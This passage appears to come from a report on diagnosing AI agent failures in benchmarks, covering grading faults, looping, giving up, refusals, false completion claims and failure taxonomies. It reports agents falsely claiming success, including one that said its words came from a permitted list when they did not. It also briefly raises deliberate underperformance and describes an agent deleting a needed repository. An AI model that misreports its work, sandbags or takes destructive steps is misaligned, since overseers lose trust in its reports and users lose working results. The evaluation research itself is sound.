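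Changing the scaffold affected the score more than the grading errors did. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list the same model at 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. Many of the failures with CORE-Agent look spurious by METR's standard, because Claude Code was already available and finding better tools took little work.

Correcting the grading for one model can also distort comparisons with others. AIGazine compares Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95% with 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The leaderboard lists the same 62% alongside the 78% that Opus 4.5 scored before human review, so Sonnet 4.5's score is apparently uncorrected. If the grader rejected correct answers from Opus 4.5, it may have rejected some from Sonnet 4.5 too.

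### The audit of τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues' audit of τ-bench Airline shows how much such faults can affect a whole benchmark. The company Sierra developed τ-bench to measure whether agents can work reliably in customer service. In each of the 50 airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The grader compares the result with a stored set of correct actions. Faults can occur in the database, the stored actions or the instructions to the language model that plays the customer.

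The usual score is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Kirgis and colleagues used k = 5 and estimated it as

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k),

where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is the number of those runs that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passes nine of ten runs on a task has a success rate of 90% but a pass^5 of only 126/252, or 50%. With exactly five runs, a single failure reduces the task's score to zero.

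Pass^5 is the chance that an agent passes a task five times in a row, so it is very sensitive to occasional faults. If the simulated customer misstates the request in one conversation out of five, and the agent always fails when this happens, an otherwise perfect agent has a success rate of 80%. Its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the same simple scaffold. To find suspect tasks, they looked for two patterns:

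- Agents as a whole succeeded less than 5% of the time.
- More capable agents failed relatively more often than less capable ones.

A very low success rate may only mean that a task is hard, but difficulty should not make more capable agents do worse than less capable ones. One possible explanation is that the answer key requires the agent to break the written policy, so a careful agent refuses and fails while a careless one may pass. The researchers used these patterns to develop the rubric that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied. The 25 tasks that the researchers themselves judged faulty fall into three groups.

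| Kind of fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inconsistency | 9 | The stored answer requires a cancellation or a change of destination that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The task refers to a "wasted" certificate without defining the term; the simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price; a data-type error makes the grader reject correct actions |

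Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

The agents reliably passed almost none of the faulty tasks. Their average of 20.8% over all 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks passed reliably, and their average of 40.0% over the 25 sound tasks is equivalent to 10. The 25 faulty tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, an average pass^5 of 1.6%, which is why the score nearly doubled when the researchers removed them. This is strong evidence that the faulty tasks were uninformative about differences between agents. It is weaker evidence that the agents would reach 40% on repaired versions, since these might be harder or easier than the sound tasks.

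The method also checks only for errors that lower scores. The rubric applied only to failed runs, and the search for suspect tasks began with unusually low scores. The method would probably miss a fault that lets an agent pass without doing the work, so the corrected score could still be too high in places.

Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their audit that researchers at Amazon AGI had already audited the same benchmark. Each audit found about half of the 50 tasks faulty. The Amazon team flagged 24, and Kirgis and colleagues also flagged 20 of those. Overall, the two audits agreed on 41 tasks (kappa 0.64). Some of the disagreement looks like oversight. Kirgis and colleagues describe tasks 45 and 46 as having the same fault, a certificate that the customer should not receive, but the Amazon audit flagged only one of them.

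The agents also had weaknesses on the sound tasks. In 13 of the 25, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

Checking every task is practical with 50 tasks but not with thousands. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts reviewers must read to rule out a fault that affects at least 5% of runs. If a reviewer notices the fault in 80% of affected transcripts, the chance of missing it in all n transcripts is at most (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at n = 75. The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent, but a wrong stored answer affects every run of its task, so 75 runs spread over 75 tasks are much better evidence than 75 runs of ten tasks.

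### CORE-Bench and the limits of the task

A reviewer has to know what the task includes before calling an obstacle a fault. The missing package in the invented run was a task bug because, according to the instructions, it would be available. CORE-Bench leaves Python packages uninstalled on purpose, and the agent has to work out which ones a paper's code needs and get them to run together. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists "dependency management" among the abilities the benchmark tests, so a failed installation there can count as the agent's failure.

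A transcript alone may not show whether a problem is a tool failure or an intended part of the task. Mohl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same rubric for tool failures. GPT-5.4 often flagged installation trouble in CORE-Bench as a fault, while Sonnet 4.6 classified it as part of the task. The researchers agreed with Sonnet 4.6's classification, and they suggest that scanners may do worse on tool failures because transcripts lack information about the benchmark's intended design.

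The leaderboard researchers' rubric for CORE-Bench instead counts a dependency error as an environmental barrier if it is "impassable" and not caused by the agent misusing its tools. In one example, an outdated component prevented the agent from installing the machine-learning library torch. The 40% of failed CORE-Bench runs with a barrier may therefore include some that the benchmark's designers would call ordinary failures. GPT-5 also flagged a barrier in 11% of successful runs. Either the agent got past an obstacle that GPT-5 had labeled impassable, or the agent did not need what the obstacle blocked.

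A better test is whether any route to success existed with the tools the agent had. If the required version of a package is no longer available anywhere and no substitute works, the task is broken for everyone. If another agent or a human tester with the same access solves the problem by choosing an older version, the first agent lacked skill or persistence. A success in another run shows that a route exists, but a task that every agent fails may still be possible.

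An installation problem can make a score misleading for some uses, even when the problem is solvable. Environment set-up was by far the most common reason for failure on CORE-Bench's medium-difficulty tasks, and Mohl and colleagues think this makes the benchmark less useful for its main aim, reproducing scientific papers. The score still indicates whether an agent could do the whole job unaided. But a low score would be weak evidence that a model cannot help someone with dangerous research, since that person could install the packages and leave the analysis to the model.

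Set-up failures can also hide other faults. Mohl and colleagues found that frequent installation problems obscured two faults unrelated to the agent's ability: command time-outs and failed calls to an outside vision model. An agent that doesn't get the code running never reaches the step that needs the vision model, so the failed calls may appear in the transcripts only after a more capable agent gets that far.

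## Looping, giving up, refusing and declaring success too early

Even when the tools, task and grader work, an agent can fail by repeating a useless action, abandoning the task, refusing it or reporting a success it hasn't achieved. METR classes most behaviour of this kind as spurious, but it can also come from a missing ability, a fault in the scaffold or pressure from a limit. A reviewer therefore has to identify the behaviour before looking for its cause.

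| Behaviour | Definition | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent takes nearly the same action at least three times in a row with the same result, and nothing has changed that could produce a different one | Identical calls and errors, sometimes until a limit ends the run |
| Giving up | The agent stops working with budget left and does not claim to have finished | A request for help, a statement that the task is impossible, a wild guess, or messages without tool calls |
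| Refusing | The agent declines the task, or a step it needs, because of what the task asks for | A refusal in a message or inside a tool call, or a policy warning from the model provider |
| Premature completion | The agent stops and reports success although the work is incomplete or wrong | A completion message that the files or the grader contradict |

Published studies often define these categories differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the stated requirements, whatever the agent claims about it. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, classifies failed runs that end before the 50-step limit by their score on the task's rubric. A run that scored at least 0.67 is a "premature stop", and in any other the agent "gave up". This rule can be applied without reading the transcript, but it measures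 how far the agent got, not why it stopped. For example, Claude Opus ended one planning task after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, which counts as "gave up" but would have been a "premature stop" at 0.67.

Deliberate underperformance can look like any of these four behaviours, and a transcript may not settle whether it occurred.

### Looping

Repetition alone is a poor sign of a loop. *iOSWorld* tested a detector that flagged three or more nearly identical actions in a row, but it also flagged harmless scrolling and taps that happened to land close together. The detector was reliable only for an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5, whose loops were obvious, including one of 38 identical swipes.

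In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, to label 310 transcripts from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose outages in computer systems. The agents were built on Gemini-3-Flash (100 runs), Kimi-K2 (105) and GPT-OSS-120B (105). Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. The repetition was often part of the job, since engineers also check the same reading several times to see whether a service has recovered. Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, which suggests that it sometimes failed because it checked too little.

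Once a reviewer has found a true loop, the next step is to examine the feedback the agent received. An empty reply or a truncated error message gives the agent no reason to change course. A misleading error is worse, for example when a payment goes through but the tool reports a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents under such conditions. An agent that retried after each error succeeded on about 58% of tasks and often carried out the same action twice. Success rose to about 80% with a tool wrapper that checked whether the action had already happened and did not retry, and to about 72% with one that checked and then retried. Much of what looked like a fault in the agent therefore came from poor feedback, and changing the scaffold fixed it.

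The feedback also has to stay in the agent's context. Some scaffolds drop old messages to save space, and an agent may repeat a failed command because the first error is no longer in its context. The UK AI Security Institute used a scaffold that returned earlier messages to the model but not its earlier reasoning, so the model could lose its reasons for rejecting an approach. In the ITBench transcripts, Sebin and colleagues found lost conversation history in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 7% of Kimi-K2's and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. To tell whether an agent lost the feedback or ignored it, a reviewer needs the text the model received when it repeated the action, which can be shorter than the full log.

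If the agent had a readable error in its context, its next message narrows the possibilities:

- It does not mention the error. This points to a habit of retrying or a weakness in using feedback.
- It describes a sensible alternative and then issues the old command. Sebin and colleagues found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs.
- It considers other routes and rejects them for bad reasons, or writes that none exists. This points to missing knowledge.

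An evaluator can test the first two explanations by interrupting the agent to say that the command has failed four times and that it should try something else, without naming an alternative. If the agent then finds a working route, it had the ability and the loop was keeping it from using it. If it starts repeating another hopeless command, a rule against repetition would not have prevented the failure.

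Loops also use up an agent's steps, and a reviewer who sees only the last one may blame the step limit. *Trace2World* (2026), a study of agents that operate app interfaces, examined 613 failed attempts that reached their step limit. In 511 of them (83%), the agent passed no new checkpoint in its last ten actions. More steps would probably have helped few of those runs, though some tasks require long stretches of useful work between checkpoints. The other 102 were still making progress and are better candidates for a longer limit.

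### A count from 2025

METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), contains an early comparison of such failures across two generations of models. Kwa, West and colleagues sampled 31 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and 32 by an agent built on o1 (December 2024), read the transcripts and gave each run one label.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
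|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment of the task | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Looping fell from 39% of the sampled failures for GPT-4 to 6% for o1, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Kwa and colleagues took this as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. The rise in abandonment is less certain. Each run could have only one label, so when loops became rare, the combined share of the other categories had to grow. Without the looping runs, abandonment accounts for 8 of 19 failures (42%) for GPT-4 and 16 of 30 (53%) for o1, and these samples are too small to establish a difference of that size. The o1 agent's failures also came from harder tasks, because it had succeeded at more of the easy ones.

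"Premature abandonment" covered both agents that submitted a nonsensical answer and those that submitted a solution without checking it, so the count doesn't separate o1's 16 cases into giving up and premature completion.

Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the figures describe the change from one to the other, not current rates. The UK AI Security Institute's manual review of nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 shows a similar pattern. The oldest model from developer B made repetitive tool calls, while the newest from developer A switched back and forth between approaches.

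### Giving up

Three benchmarks recorded how failed runs ended. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which the agent helps a patient obtain care. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tested agents on tasks that span several devices.

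| Tasks | Failed runs | Agent ended the run | Agent reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long command-line tasks, 90 minutes | 660 | 19% | 79% |
| Patient cases, 150 actions | 1,053 | 71% | 21% |
| Tasks across several devices | Not given | 58% | 42% |

These shares reflect the limits more than the agents' persistence. The command-line runs lasted 88.9 minutes on average, so most agents were still working when time ran out. In the patient cases, many agents used fewer than half of their allowed actions. The figure of 660 may be incomplete, since the same paper reports 732 runs below its pass mark.

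An agent that ends a run early may have given up or may believe it has finished. Partial credit helps distinguish the two. In the command-line tasks, runs that Kimi K2.6 ended early averaged only 0.11 out of 1, which Li and colleagues describe as abandoning tasks with most of the work left. Kimi K2.7 Code's early exits averaged 0.51. The agent's closing message is better evidence than the score, because an agent can claim success after doing almost nothing.

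Giving up is harder to see in transcripts from scaffolds that do not let an agent end the run. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, a run ended only when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold prompted the agent to continue. An agent that had given up therefore appeared in the results as having exhausted its budget. The researchers used the term "eventual soft refusal" for cases where the agent made a first attempt, then declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, gave the user instructions or summarised its progress, and made no further tool calls. This behaviour fits the definition of giving up better than that of refusing, because the agent did not object to the task itself.

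The institute found these cases by looking at message length and tool calls. For three of the nine models, messages grew longer during the run, and longer messages coincided with fewer tool calls. Their median message had nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. The institute then had GPT-4.1 read the agents' messages one at a time, on ten tasks that no model had solved. Three models from developer B called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20–60% of their messages. The two newest models almost never did. The percentages are approximate because the institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels.

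One plausible reason agents stop early is that developers train models to hold conversations, in which it is normal to do part of the work and wait for a reply. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent built on qwen3.7-max that was assigned a complete research project. It produced a hypothesis in four turns, wrote no code, and stopped after about 65 seconds with the words "Ready for your next instruction." A reviewer can test this explanation by replying "continue". If the agent then does competent work, the failure came from a habit of taking turns. Prompting the agent to continue does not work for every model. The institute's scaffold sent such prompts automatically, and its standing instructions indicated that no user would step in, yet for three models over a quarter of messages still contained no tool call.

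An agent that gives up may also name an obstacle, and the reviewer should check whether it existed. One agent in the institute's study said it could not continue because it had no access to the program files it was supposed to analyse. If the files were missing, the task was broken, but if they were on the machine, the agent had failed to find or open them. Another agent's transcript of the same task may show where they were.

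Budget pressure can explain an early stop only if the agent thought its budget was running out. A reviewer can check for this by looking for a remaining-budget figure in the agent's input and remarks about time or tokens in its messages. In the patient cases, the scaffold displayed the number of remaining actions at every step, so ignorance of the budget cannot explain why agents ended 744 runs with required work unfinished. Only 3% of those runs contained no operations, so refusal to start doesn't explain most of them either.

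Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Without the route, all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs had ended before the action limit. A model with a fixed tendency to stop early would have done so with the route too, so the agents apparently stopped because they couldn't identify a next step or didn't detect that work remained. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because a route supplies both the next step and the point at which the work is finished.

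If finding the route is part of what the task tests, most of these early stops should be labeled as real failures, even though they look like the disposition that METR classes as spurious. Telling the agent to "keep working while you have budget" may not help, because an agent that cannot find the next step could just use up its remaining actions on useless calls.

### Refusing

Refusals can distort the record of a run even when they are easy to recognise. In the UK AI Security Institute's set of 6,390 transcripts, about 30% of those from one model, which the institute calls B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this sentence through the tool for submitting flags, which rejected it as an incorrect flag and prompted B4 to try again. Submissions were unlimited, and B4 called the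 tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

Such a run also meets the definition of looping, and in a list of tool calls the agent appears to be guessing flags at random. Only the content of the submissions shows that it was refusing. The repetition came from the scaffold, which had no rule for ending a run after a refusal. A reviewer should therefore check for refusals before counting repetitions, and should search tool calls as well as the agent's messages.

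Simple searches for fixed phrases worked well here, finding standard refusals in transcripts from B4 and another model, B5, and usage-policy warnings in B5's. A refusal in the model's own words comes from its training, and rewording the task or fine-tuning the model might remove it. The policy warnings come from the developer's monitoring, which may interrupt a model that would otherwise have continued. An evaluator with special access can ask the developer to switch this monitoring off, and it would not affect a thief running stolen weights.

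Refusals can also hide a lack of ability, since "I can't" may express unwillingness or incapacity. Three observations help to tell them apart:

- **Timing.** A refusal before the first command is a reaction to the request. One that follows a series of failed exploits may be a way of giving up.
- **Other attempts.** If the agent refuses a task in four attempts and solves it in the other six, it has the ability. If it never gets past the refusal, the transcripts contain no evidence either way.
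- **A harmless equivalent.** An evaluator can ask the agent to find the same flaw in code that it is supposed to repair. Success shows that it can recognise the flaw, although exploiting the flaw may take further skill.

The second observation could not settle B4's case, though the institute thought the model might have had a much higher pass rate without the refusals.

How much refusals lower the score depends on how they are spread across tasks. The institute's headline figure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task would have been 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, and the headline figure would have changed little. But if it had refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, all of those tasks would have counted as unsolved. In a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks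 that no model solved, B4 barely used the command-line and Python tools on seven of them, which suggests that its refusals were concentrated on certain tasks. A refusal rate for each task is therefore more informative than a single rate for the model.

A partial refusal is easier to miss. An agent may scan a network and write most of an exploit, then decline to run it. It may also stop at a step it was trained to treat with caution. In one *iOSWorld* task, an agent built on GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly after 8 steps but never pressed the final "Request" button. *iOSWorld* classifies this as a premature stop. The agent may have thought it was finished, or it may have avoided spending the user's money without confirmation. Its closing message would help distinguish the two, as would a second run in which the user approves the purchase in advance.

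### Declaring success too early

False reports of success are common in recent tests. In the patient cases, blind reviewers classified each agent's closing summary. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Accuracy varied greatly between models, with Claude Opus 5 right in 88% of its completion claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. The classification was itself uncertain, since the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48) and others had to resolve their disagreements. Vasudevan and colleagues left out a further 34% of all summaries, which mixed finished and unfinished work.

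Agents sometimes falsely report success after doing almost no work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which act in a simulated physical space, and recorded the state of the task at the moment of each report. For the ten main models, 65–88% of false success reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed any relevant object. Some models instead used up their budget without ever reporting, even after they had reached the goal.

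Other agents stop just short of success. Li and colleagues call an early exit with a score of at least 0.75 a "false finish", and found 14 among 124 early exits. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. When so many models stop at nearly the same point, a reviewer should suspect the task as well as the agents. The benchmark deliberately hides most of its checks, and the visible ones cover only file formats and simple examples. The specification is at fault if a careful person could not tell from the instructions what was still missing, but if the instructions do contain the requirement, all seven agents overlooked it.

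To assess a claim of completion, a reviewer can look at what the agent did between its last change and its final message. If the agent checked nothing, that suggests a habit of finishing without checking. If it ran a check that contradicts the claim, that suggests it misread or misreported the result. Often the agent checked the wrong thing. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to fix a document's layout by replacing words with shorter synonyms from a permitted list. The agent chose words that were not on the list. It confirmed that the layout warnings had gone, wrote that its replacements came from the list, and stopped.

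Sebin and colleagues call this kind of failure "incorrect verification" and describe it as the strongest predictor of failure in the ITBench transcripts. For Gemini-3-Flash, they report a 52% increase in failed runs compared with successful ones. The finding is weaker than it sounds because some of the association is true by definition, since an agent that wrongly approves its own final answer has a wrong answer. They also list incorrect verification as both a fatal flaw and a recoverable one. It can be either, depending on the run, because an agent may wrongly approve an early draft and correct it later. The label alone therefore can't identify the cause of a failure.

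### When the agent cannot see its own mistake

Premature completion is the hardest of the four behaviours to classify, because the agent may lack the ability to notice that its work is wrong. The blank in the invented run's results file is visible enough to pass METR's check with non-experts, but many errors are harder to see. An agent that writes a subtly wrong algorithm, tests it on easy inputs and reports success may lack the expertise to think of hard inputs.

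Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how much of the problem comes from agents failing to check their work. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and used language models to find the point in each transcript where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution to see whether it was right when the agent checked it.

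| Stage | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Check exposes a wrong solution | 61.4% |
| Agent repairs an error it has detected | 49.4% |
| Solution is correct when the check finds no error | 51.5% |

The agents almost always checked their work, so they didn't need an instruction to do so. They detected and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong first solutions (the second row multiplied by the third). When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only about half the time. Most of these agents' premature completions seem to come from a limited ability to find errors. The scaffold may have encouraged the checking, as Luo and colleagues discuss, and other agents may check less.

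*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6–14% of turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous study, because the two measured different moments. An agent can make a dozen edits without testing each one and still test the finished result.

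Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of reminders by comparing 17 ways of adding checks, using seven coding models and two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. A system prompt instruction to run and inspect the work raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. A request to recheck the work just before finishing raised it by 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. Results varied widely between models, and with the late request, Terminal-Bench accuracy rose 15.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max and fell 4.8 for Kimi-K2.7-Code. The figures for single models are noisy because each model had only three attempts per task on a subset of each benchmark.

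Two of their transcripts show why a reminder can help or hurt. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 first checked only that its output files existed and had the right number of rows. With the reminder, it went back to a requirement about the direction of links in a graph, corrected the file and passed, so it had the ability but hadn't used it at first. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max passed without the reminder. With it, the agent deleted a repository to prepare a further test, lost a component that the task required, and failed. Under METR's definitions, a fix with such side effects suggests a tradeoff failure rather than a spurious one.

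A reminder carries no information about whether the work is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a stronger form of help, in which coding agents were told only that verification had failed. One such message after each failed submission raised completion by 8–16 points for every model. However, the agents also broke working features more often while making repairs. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the first message recovered 30% of the missed tasks. Repeating it for up to eight rounds raised this to 54–59%, with little gain after the fourth. More than 40% of the missed tasks remained even though the agents had been told that something was wrong.

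These experiments suggest a series of prompts that can identify which ability the agent lacks. An evaluator restores the state just before the final submission and gives the agent a little more help each time.

| What the agent hears | What a success suggests |
|---|---|
| "Check your work before you finish" | It could find and repair the error but had not looked properly |
| "The result is wrong" | It could find the error once it knew that there was one |
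| "This part of the result is wrong" | It could repair the error but could not find it |

If the agent fails even with the third message, it probably cannot do the repair, and its premature report of success was not the main reason for the failure. Each extra attempt also gives the agent another chance to succeed by luck, so a fair comparison needs control runs with the same number of attempts but without the message.

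Other forms of help are harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model review the work and report its findings to the agent, accuracy rose by 5.9–9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9–6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at no more than 1.25 times the usual cost. That cost is low enough to count as the moderate elicitation that METR expects. But the gain came from both models together, so it doesn't show that the first could have found its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over their unfinished runs, checked the work and repaired it. The smaller models' pass rates rose by 9.7–16.9 points, but this doesn't show whether training brought out a skill they already had or taught them a new one.

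As with elicitation in general, how much help a test should allow depends on the threat. An attacker who uses a model to break into a server learns at once whether the attack worked, and can tell the model to try again. A test of that threat should therefore include the message "the result is wrong", and failures that disappear after it are weak evidence that the model is safe. If the threat is an agent that works for days without supervision, often nobody will be there to send that message. An agent that cannot recognise its own errors is then less capable at the work being tested, and its premature reports of success should count as failures.

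## Failure taxonomies built from annotated transcripts and how far annotators agree

Readers can compare failure counts across studies only if annotators sort failures the same way. Several research groups have therefore written taxonomies, which are fixed lists of failure categories with definitions. To test a taxonomy, they have several annotators label the same transcripts independently and measure how often the labels match. Agreement ranges from moderate to near-perfect, depending on what the annotators had to decide and how the researchers ran the test.

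### From open reading to a codebook

The usual method is grounded theory, which comes from sociology. Researchers derive the categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis:

1. **Open coding.** Readers go through each transcript and write a short, concrete description of whatever went wrong, such as "says the file has downloaded, but the download failed".
2. **Comparison.** They compare each new description with the earlier ones, merge those that describe the same thing and group related ones.
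3. **Saturation.** They stop when new transcripts no longer produce new kinds of failure.
4. **Codebook.** They write a definition for each category, with examples and rules for borderline cases.
5. **Agreement test.** Several annotators apply the codebook to the same transcripts without consulting each other.

The last two steps often overlap, because researchers use the disagreements to improve the definitions and then test again. Agreement rises partly because the codebook gets better and partly because the annotators learn to think alike.

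### MAST and its language-model judge

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build MAST, the taxonomy behind the ITBench labels in the previous section. Six experts read 150 transcripts of programming and mathematics tasks from five multi-agent systems, which divide a task among several agents with different roles. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them, or about 48 minutes per transcript if the experts divided the transcripts equally.

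MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below are of all the labels in the final data set.

| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Ignoring a task requirement, repeating steps, losing earlier context |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 24% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

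The label "information withholding" applies to a transcript in which an agent that controlled a phone did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

The group names can mislead a reader who wants to know whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. Cemri and colleagues class repeated steps as a system design issue, although the model may be causing the repetition. They accept that some failures come from the limits of current models, but they concentrated on patterns that better system design could reduce.

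To test the definitions, three annotators labelled five transcripts in each of three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the taxonomy each time. The discussions took about ten hours in all, and the annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds. A further test on two systems and two benchmarks not used to develop the taxonomy gave a kappa of 0.79. The published human labels cover 21 transcripts, 15 of them from the first three rounds, so the further test apparently used six.

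Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger collection of 1,642 transcripts. The model read each transcript with the definitions and some examples from the human annotators. *MAD*, the public release of the data, stores a yes or no for each of the 14 modes. On transcripts that experts had also labelled, o1 performed as follows:

| Measure | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
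| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 77% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 68% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

An accuracy of 94% overstates how well the judge detects failures, because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts. The figures in the table imply that the experts answered yes about 16% of the time, so a judge that always answered no would have been right about 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Even with examples, o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures that the experts saw.

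The test was also too small to show how well o1 recognises any single mode. With 21 transcripts and 14 modes, there were at most 294 answers, and only about 46 of them would have been yes.

Results for one judge may not apply to another judge or labelling method. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that judge models could disagree on the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, applied MAST only to failed runs and reported 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. The 87.5% figure isn't directly comparable with o1's 94%, because picking the main failure from 14 modes is harder than answering 14 questions whose answer is usually no.

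### AgentRx and the critical failure

MAST can give a run several labels without indicating which one mattered most. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the critical failure, defined as the first failure from which the agent does not recover, and give it exactly one label. Their benchmark has 170 failed runs, up from 115 in an earlier version. Of these, 39 are customer-service runs from τ-bench, 42 are from Flash, a system that investigates cloud outages, and 44 are from Magentic-One, which coordinates agents for web and file tasks. The other 45 are from earlier data sets, including MAST's.

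The annotators marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from, before choosing the critical one. That choice matters most in long runs, such as the 44 Magentic-One runs, which contained 295 failures, or nearly seven each. The researchers fixed the category definitions before labelling the 45 runs from earlier data sets, so they could check whether the categories fitted new material.

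| Category | What happened at the critical step | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's output | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required action or took an unplanned one | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information it needed at that point | 21 |
| Invention of new information | The agent made up, changed or left out information without justification | 17 |
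| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misread the user's goal and made a wrong plan | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent could not connect to a tool or service | 8 |
| Intent not supported | The agent had no tool for the requested action | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent made a malformed tool call | 1 |

The counts follow from the percentages that Barke and colleagues give for each source, which leave one run without a category.

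Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One. Their pairwise kappas were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, with a reported mean of 0.89. The researchers then used the disagreements to refine the definitions and resolved ambiguous cases with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Labelling took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours for the whole benchmark.

### Why a symptom label does not settle the cause

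Neither taxonomy classifies failures as spurious or real. The table below applies METR's definitions to some of their categories.

| Likely class | Categories | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | System failure, guardrails triggered | The task may be meant to test how agents cope with unreliable services or blocked websites |
| Real | Misinterpretation of tool output, invention of new information, intent–plan misalignment; MAST's incorrect verification | The scaffold may have cut the output short, or the instructions may have been ambiguous |
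| Undecided | Plan adherence failure, under-specified intent, intent not supported, invalid invocation; MAST's step repetition, context loss and premature termination | The reviewer needs to know why it happened and how easily someone could fix it |

On this reading, the label alone points to a spurious failure in 18 of the 170 AgentRx runs and a real one in 82, and leaves 69 undecided. Even the 82 classified as real are uncertain, because the labels record what happened but not how easily someone could fix it.

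MAST's label for context loss covers two different problems. The scaffold may have deleted an earlier answer, which a few lines of code might fix, or the agent may have overlooked an answer still in its context, which METR would count as a real failure.

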